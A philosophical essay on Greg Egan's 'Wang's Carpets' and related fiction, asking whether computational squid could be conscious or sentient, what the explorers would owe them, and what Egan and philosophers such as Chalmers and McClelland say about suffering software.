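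The philosopher Tim Maudlin posed a harder case in a 1989 argument, which Chalmers mentions in a note and leaves for another occasion. To apply it to the carpet, suppose the ocean loses the ability to make one kind of tile that would never have appeared during a certain squid's life. Every row grows just as it would have, but strictly speaking the edge no longer runs the whole computation, because it would go wrong in a case that never arises. It is hard to believe that the squid loses consciousness for this reason. Yet one could keep removing unused possibilities until each place on the edge could make only the tile that in fact grows there, and the ocean would then simply be copying a plan.

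*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) approaches the same problem from the other side. It argues that over a limited time every open system goes through the trace of any given run of a program, meaning the sequence of states on that run. If the trace is enough and unused possibilities don't matter, minds are everywhere again. A functionalist might reply that each row must produce the next, which happens in a growing carpet but not in a copied one. This seems the best reply, though it leaves open how many possibilities the ocean can lose before the rows stop producing each other. Chalmers's condition works well for telling computers from rocks, but it is less convincing as an account of what a squid feels at a given moment.

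### The squid's self-model

If the carpet does run the squid, the remaining question is whether the squid are conscious. Karpal argues from their anatomy that they are. He has mapped an organ that combines information from the squid's skin and has more connections than a citizen's brain. It represents the squid's surroundings, including the bodies of other squid and the last known positions of a few smaller creatures. When another squid is present, the symbols for its body link to a small, crude model of a squid's mind, with memory and short-term goals. Further links lead to a better model, which Karpal takes to represent the squid's own thoughts.

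Karpal has only begun to analyse how the organ works, and his suggestion that the squid are gossiping is a guess. Seeing a squid act on a false belief about another squid would help show that it uses the miniature as a model, since resemblance alone doesn't make a small structure a model of a larger one.

The opening chapter of *Diaspora* gives an example of a model of this kind. An orphan, a new citizen without parents, meets three citizens in a virtual square and notices a fourth figure, which is its own image. It builds a symbol for this fourth citizen from its own goals and mental pictures, then reuses the design for the others. At first it expects one of them, Inoshiro, to do whatever the orphan itself plans to do. Those predictions keep failing, so the model of Inoshiro stops copying the orphan's own plans and begins to fit Inoshiro's behaviour.

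Later the orphan flies ahead of an asteroid to show a crowd where the rock is going, and discovers that the crowd already knew. When asked why Inoshiro thinks the orphan did this, it replies that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks. The only citizen whose thoughts it can know with certainty is itself. Its separate model of its own mind becomes redundant, and the links now loop back to the mind itself. "I know what I'm thinking," it says. The program that has been growing the orphan checks the orphan's mind against the polis's definition of self-awareness for the 5,023rd time, finds every criterion met, and makes it a citizen named Yatima.

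Egan never lists the criteria, so we can't tell whether a squid would meet them. But he stresses that Yatima's finished self-model is not a miniature, while the one Karpal has found is. The squid seem more like the orphan shortly before the last step. They could still be conscious, because Egan gives the orphan a simple stream of consciousness long before it has any idea that it exists. For a while it even uses "I" and "me" just as a matter of grammar.

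### Is a self-model the right test?

Egan's orphan suggests that a self-model isn't necessary for consciousness, and so do real infants. Babies don't usually recognise themselves in a mirror until well into their second year, and they start thinking about their own thoughts even later. Yet few people think that a newborn feels nothing when it cries, or that a dog feels nothing when someone treads on its paw. Babies and dogs may have a simpler self-model, such as a map of the body, but counting that would make the test much easier to pass than the one Karpal had in mind.

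A self-model does not seem to be sufficient either. A laptop keeps a list of its own running programs and shuts some down when memory runs short. Short programs known as quines print their own complete code. Nobody thinks a quine is conscious, though it describes itself perfectly. The squid have a better claim than the quine because their self-model connects to perception, memory and goals. But then the evidence for their consciousness is the whole arrangement, not just the self-model.

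Karpal's inference looks shakier because the explorers themselves regularly use models of minds, including their own, that they don't consider conscious. Paolo consults a model of himself before he enters the squid's world. In the 1995 version he also carries a partial model of Elena, which he lets fade when she wants to be alone with her feelings. Egan describes the model of Elena as non-sentient, as well as another that Paolo used before the voyage to decide when to wake.

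In Egan's world, the program that grows orphans usually can't predict what an untried change to their code will do without carrying out every computation the new mind would, and Egan says that doing so would create the mind. A rough model of Paolo is therefore a tool, while a complete one is another Paolo, and Egan doesn't say where between them consciousness begins. The same doubt applies to a squid, which is simpler than a citizen but much more than a forecast of one.

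Philosophers can't settle for Karpal whether the squid are conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) lists ten features that a theorist could reasonably think every conscious being, human or alien, must have. One is that experiences involve some awareness or representation of themselves, which is close to Karpal's test. Karpal also has some evidence for two others, that experiences belong to a single unified stream and that they are available for planning and memory. He has no evidence on whether a squid's experience would seem to last a moment, as ours does, or on whether consciousness must be either definitely present or definitely absent. Schwitzgebel argues that we can't learn which of the ten are essential through introspection or by analyzing the concept of consciousness, and that we won't soon learn it from science.

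What Karpal should examine next depends on which of the leading theories of consciousness he accepts. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents that state to itself, so a supporter would examine the self-model first. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when its contents become available throughout the mind, so a supporter would care more about what the central organ sends out and where it goes. Further mapping could show Karpal whether the squid meet either condition, but it couldn't show him which condition matters.

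## What would be owed to the squid

The explorers had to decide how to treat the life on Orpheus before any of them suspected the squid existed. Putting anything into the ocean counts as an escalation of contact, which Carter-Zimmerman allows only if two-thirds of its citizens agree.

### The vote on the microprobes

The proposal in the 1995 story is to release a few million microprobes that would leave only a few kilojoules of waste heat in the water. A cautious group would rather watch from orbit for another decade, or even a thousand years, and anyone who finds the wait dull can sleep through it.

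Paolo's friend Liesl argues for caution. The neutrino images show nothing much smaller than a metre, so nobody knows what else might live beneath the carpets. She suggests waiting a few hundred Orphean years in case a tsunami throws part of the ocean onto land. Paolo objects that whole species could appear and die out unseen in that time, which would be a great pity. Liesl replies that damaging an ecology or a culture through haste would be a tragedy.

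Elena thinks there is nothing to damage. The carpets have no predators, don't look for food and drift with the currents, so they have no use for sense organs. Even if they were intelligent, which she considers very unlikely on so young a planet, they would hardly notice robots a million times smaller than themselves. Paolo points out that his ignorance doesn't guarantee safety. She answers that only sending the probes will end it. The motion to send them passes with 72 per cent in favour and 5 per cent abstaining.

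Elena was right that the carpets react to nothing around them. But a carpet would drift the same way whether it held a thousand squid or none, so its behaviour in the water couldn't show whether it held any. She also assumed that a creature must notice an intrusion to be harmed by it. No squid could sense a probe, but a probe that disturbed the growing edge might change the tiles that make up a squid's body and memories. The probes were designed to read the carpets without removing any molecules, so they probably did no harm.

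Waiting would probably not have revealed the squid either, because finding them meant reading individual tiles. Liesl's policy would have spared the squid a small risk, but nobody would have known they existed. At a party after the first results, before Karpal has found the squid, the winners of the vote gloat that the ocean contains only carpets. Paolo voted with them, but he is tempted to say that anything could have been down there, including creatures vulnerable in ways nobody could predict, and that they had been lucky.

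### Consciousness and sentience

Karpal bases his case for consciousness on the squid's self-models and social contact, from which we can infer almost nothing about pleasure or pain. In the chapter, Egan also gives the squid short-term goals and "simple tropisms" (automatic movements towards or away from things). These are the closest thing to evidence of feeling, but an organism can pursue a goal without enjoying or minding anything. Few people think a bacterium swimming towards food feels hunger as a dog does.

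Some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines Vulcans who are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain, and he thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, and Karpal is right about the squid, the explorers would need a serious reason to end a squid's life. It is harder to say what else they would owe it, because nobody can hurt or comfort a being to which nothing feels good or bad. They could still frustrate its goals, and perhaps that would wrong it.

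Others hold that only sentience, the capacity for good or bad feelings, matters. If so, Karpal has not yet shown that anyone owes the squid anything. The philosopher Tom McClelland takes this view in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024). A University of Cambridge article gives his example of a self-driving car that consciously experiences the road in front of it. He says such a car would be a huge deal but would raise no ethical problem unless it began to have feelings about where it was going. A squid might likewise perceive its neighbours and think about its own thoughts without feeling anything good or bad.

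Karpal could also check whether an injured squid avoids whatever injured it, and whether it will give up the company of other squid to do so. These observations would not prove that the squid feels pain. But McClelland suggests the more manageable question of how pleasant or unpleasant a state would be if it were conscious. A state that made a squid stop what it was doing and avoid the cause in future would presumably be unpleasant, if it felt like anything at all. Karpal could learn this from his map of the squid's brain without first solving the problem of consciousness.

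McClelland argues that nobody can tell whether an artificial system is conscious. He thinks any answer should rest on solid scientific evidence, which so far supports neither the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness nor the view that only living things can be conscious. He recommends precautions in proportion to the risk. In the University of Cambridge article, he also warns against fussing over what is effectively a toaster while people kill around half a trillion prawns a year, despite growing evidence that prawns may suffer.

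This argument is hard to apply to the squid. In an interview with Thought Economics, McClelland said he would believe an alien species that told him it was conscious. He would not simply take a chatbot's word for it, because chatbots learned to talk from conscious people. The squid have learned nothing from people, so Karpal needn't worry that they are imitating anyone, but they haven't told him anything. Since they consist of computation, McClelland's doubt about whether computation is enough for consciousness applies to them as much as to any machine.

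Paolo is software himself, so he can't share that doubt, but he can still wonder whether the squid's computation is of the right kind and whether any of it is painful. The answers seem uncertain enough to justify easy precautions, such as keeping away from the growing edges, but they don't obviously justify giving up a great deal for the squid.

### Should anyone contact them?

The explorers leave the squid alone for the time being, which is easier to justify because the squid seem to be managing. But if the squid can suffer, they may already be suffering without any interference. They share their world with clawed creatures whose habits nobody has studied. And when a carpet breaks up, a pattern that extends along its whole edge might not survive. Egan mentions data patterns that the squid inherit, so something apparently passes from one carpet to the next, but he doesn't say whether an individual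 squid does.

Protecting the carpets is easier to defend. A carpet may feel nothing, but destroying it would also destroy its squid. The most immediate danger is contamination. In the chapter, Karpal hopes that the probes' capsules were sterile, because bacteria from Earth would feast on the huge, defenceless carpets. Hermann doubts that the bacteria could digest them, and adds that the polis checked every ship twice on the way. If Orlando's advertisement for trips to Orpheus succeeds, every new ship will need the same checks.

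Vega is a more distant threat, since it will become a red giant in about 250 million years. During the argument over the probes, Paolo wonders whether the citizens will still be around then to debate the ethics of saving Orpheus, or will have lost interest and moved on. On the story's premises, the squid could go on living in another computer, so the citizens could save them without saving the ocean.

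Contact would be much riskier. The squid know only what touches them, so the explorers would have to introduce themselves by altering tiles at the growing edge, and a mistake could injure the squid they were trying to greet. The explorers couldn't ask permission first, because asking would itself require contact.

The citizens also want something from the meeting. In the 1995 story, Paolo's Earth self sends a message saying that they must find aliens who have faced the same choices about how to live and what to become. After waiting three centuries for advice, the citizens are not impartial judges of whether a squid would enjoy talking to them. That is a good reason to take the ethics slowly. The thousands of years that Paolo expects it to take would be little hardship for the citizens, but if the squid are in pain, their pain would continue throughout the delay.

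### The squid on the ship

The squid that Karpal shows Paolo are part of a simulation Karpal is running on the polis's machines, rather than the ones in the ocean. By running it, Karpal has already done something more drastic than making contact.

The story's premises imply that Karpal has created new minds, though Egan never draws this conclusion. If software can be conscious, and the squid in the ocean are conscious because of the computation they consist of, then the squid in Karpal's simulation are conscious too. Carter-Zimmerman voted before putting tiny robots in the water, but Karpal ran his simulation alone and told nobody until he had finished.

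The citizens care about what happens to individual copies of themselves, and by that standard Karpal's squid would matter even if they only duplicated squid that existed anyway. Ninety-two citizens chose to stay awake on every ship, and when Paolo learns that the Fomalhaut ship has been lost, he briefly feels sorry for the ninety-two on board, even though other versions of them are alive. He is badly shaken when another Orlando tells him that Orlando's Earth self has died. Karpal's squid are also probably not exact duplicates. Because he partly guessed the starting edges, they have probably led lives that no squid in the ocean has led, and a bad guess could have left some of them damaged.

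Turning off the simulation need not kill the squid. The citizens freeze themselves between stars and wake unharmed, and Karpal could save the state of the edge and restart it later. Deleting that state would end the squid's lives, and so would saving it and never restarting it, although no squid would feel the difference. Egan does not say what happens to the simulation after Paolo has seen it.

Egan notices the problem in a much smaller case. Paolo's virtual courtyard has lizards, and the 1995 story, which opens *Mammoth Books presents Wang's Carpets* (2012), includes the remark "No one had asked the lizards if they wanted to be cloned". Egan doesn't explain whether the lizards are conscious.

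### Egan on software that suffers

Egan made the point more seriously in January 1998, when Marisa O'Keeffe interviewed him for the online magazine *noise!*. He was fairly sure that conscious software would exist in his lifetime, and suggested that it might be a complete simulation of a lizard. He thought some people would be as hard to convince that the program was conscious as they are about animals. He worried that we might create conscious software, and cause it a great deal of suffering, without realising. He said it would be a horrible irony if scientists gave up animal experiments in favour of simulations that felt as much pain as any lab rat.

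Egan's remarks about present-day chatbots on *Greg Egan's Home Page* (September 2025 version) are much less substantial. He asks people not to seek his endorsement for various things, including "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots". This shows a low opinion of the text but has no bearing on whether a program could suffer, so he is neither repeating nor withdrawing what he said in 1998.

In 2007 Egan applied the same worry to his own fiction. The characters in *Permutation City* seed life in the Autoverse, a simulated world with its own simplified chemistry, and let it evolve until it is intelligent. In his answers to readers, Egan said that what he most regretted about the novel was treating this idea uncritically. He thought anyone who really did it would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way. Our own ancestors went through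 the same thing, but he did not think this gave us the right to inflict it on anyone else. He had no objection to evolving simple programs for specialised tasks, but wrote that breeding and killing millions of sentient ones "would be an abomination".

The squid in the ocean arose without a designer, so nobody chose to put them through evolution. But if Karpal leaves his simulation running, whatever happens to the copies in it happens because he chose to continue.

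Egan's story *Crystal Nights* (2008) dramatises this argument. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire with an extraordinarily fast computer, wants to evolve an artificial intelligence as capable as a human. He tries to hire a researcher, Julie Dehghani, and assures her that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering involved. She asks what right they have to inflict any suffering at all, and turns down the job.

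Daniel finds someone else and fills a simulated planet with crab-like creatures called Phites. He erases ten million at once to make room for a few thousand promising ones, then starves hundreds of millions of tribes to death, hoping hunger will make the survivors cleverer. He tells himself that their suffering is shallow. When they finally learn to talk, he finds grief in a list of their topics of conversation and tells his assistant, "No more death."

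Daniel now has the sort of evidence that Karpal lacks, but the Phites were presumably suffering before he read about it. He believed that hunger didn't hurt them much because he needed them to be hungry. McClelland told Thought Economics that people's judgements about other minds are not objective, because they often have strong motives for reaching a particular answer. Daniel's reform suits him too. He makes the Phites immortal, but he stops them having children and keeps food scarce enough to force them to keep inventing things.

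Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's magazine, ran a post about the story called *BSFA nominee*, where a commenter named Abigail complained that Egan never shows why the Phites can suffer. Abigail argued that animals need pain to guide them because they have no other way of knowing how well they are doing, whereas a program can just keep score. Others answered that the Phites evolved bodies, and that the physics of their world, not a score, determines whether they survive.

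If the squid evolved in a similar way, by competing with one another inside the carpets, the same answer gives some reason to think they have feelings too. Egan reveals too little about their origins to tell whether they evolved this way.

Daniel eventually speaks to one of the Phites, Primo, and explains that he stopped the births because the computer was full. Primo asks why he didn't stop time in their world until he had built a bigger computer. Daniel replies that he needs the Phites to build it for him. Karpal doesn't need his squid to build anything, so he could freeze the simulation with every squid intact and wake them when the polis has decided what to do.
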